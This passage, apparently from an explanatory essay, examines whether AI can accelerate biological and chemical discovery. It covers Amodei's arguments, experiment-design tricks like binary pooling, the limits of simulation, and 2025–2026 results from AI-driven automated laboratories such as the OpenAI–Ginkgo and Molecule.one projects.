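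Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He also argues that a few discoveries, mostly of new tools, drive much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

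Better design can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium, and mixing compounds doesn't affect how they work. A chemist could test them one by one. Or she could number them in binary, which takes ten digits, and make ten mixtures, each containing every compound with a 1 in a particular position. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1s. She needs only ten tests instead of 1,000 and can run them all at once, but if each test takes a year, she still has to wait a year.

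Simulation can avoid the wait for experimental results where scientists know the relevant rules well enough. But it can't reveal a side effect that depends on biology missing from the simulation, for the same reason that training a model on its own text can't restore information it has lost about a disease.

### Results from automated laboratories

Experiments that AI systems designed in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence both for and against letting AI gather its own information. In one successful case, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper ways of making protein outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and beat the previous lowest cost after three. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost and 27% more protein per litre.

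The OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks project took six months, according to R&D World, or about a month per round. It shows that an AI can make good use of a very large number of experiments, but not that it could succeed with only a few. The cost figure is for one standard test protein, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant.

A second OpenAI project paired GPT-5.4 with Maria, a chemistry system from Molecule.one, to improve a reaction that drug chemists use. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* says that the project used 10,080 small reactions to raise the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the additive to try, while people approved the experiments and corrected details. Such tiny volumes tend to give low yield readings, so chemists repeated some reactions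 by hand at a larger scale. The new method did better for 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients.

In an October 2026 project, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments on a new reaction, and chemists then adjusted the plan, RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* reports. Almost all of the experiments failed because they contained two incompatible ingredients, a problem that neither the AI nor the chemists had foreseen, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. One experiment without one of those ingredients worked. After the team replaced that ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, followed by six of seven attempts at a simplified version.

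The whole project took about a month, so planning in less than 30 minutes would have saved almost nothing, as Amodei's argument implies. Better planning could have saved a good deal, because a chemist or an AI that recognised the incompatibility would have avoided the failed round. A trial run of ten reactions before the other 374 might also have prevented it.

Other projects come closer to showing that AI can manage with fewer experiments. WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026) describes AI agents that started from about 4,000 chemical changes to a family of porous materials and used simulations to pick ten promising materials for collecting water. Technology Networks' *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* reports that a system called Flex-Cat needed only 680 experiments to make a catalyst more than 2.5 times as active.

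Testing is still slower than generating ideas to test. One laboratory ran 120 experiments on light-emitting materials in 12 hours, but according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية*, AI systems now propose new materials faster than laboratories can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI produced 1,933 hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect yeast. The researchers tested hypotheses about only five of the amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*.

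These experiments are quicker than clinical trials and put no patients at risk, so they provide little evidence about how far AI could shorten the search for a dementia drug. Even in chemistry, it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from the robots'. A fair test would give the same robots to a conventional optimisation program and compare how many experiments it and the AI needed to reach the same yield.
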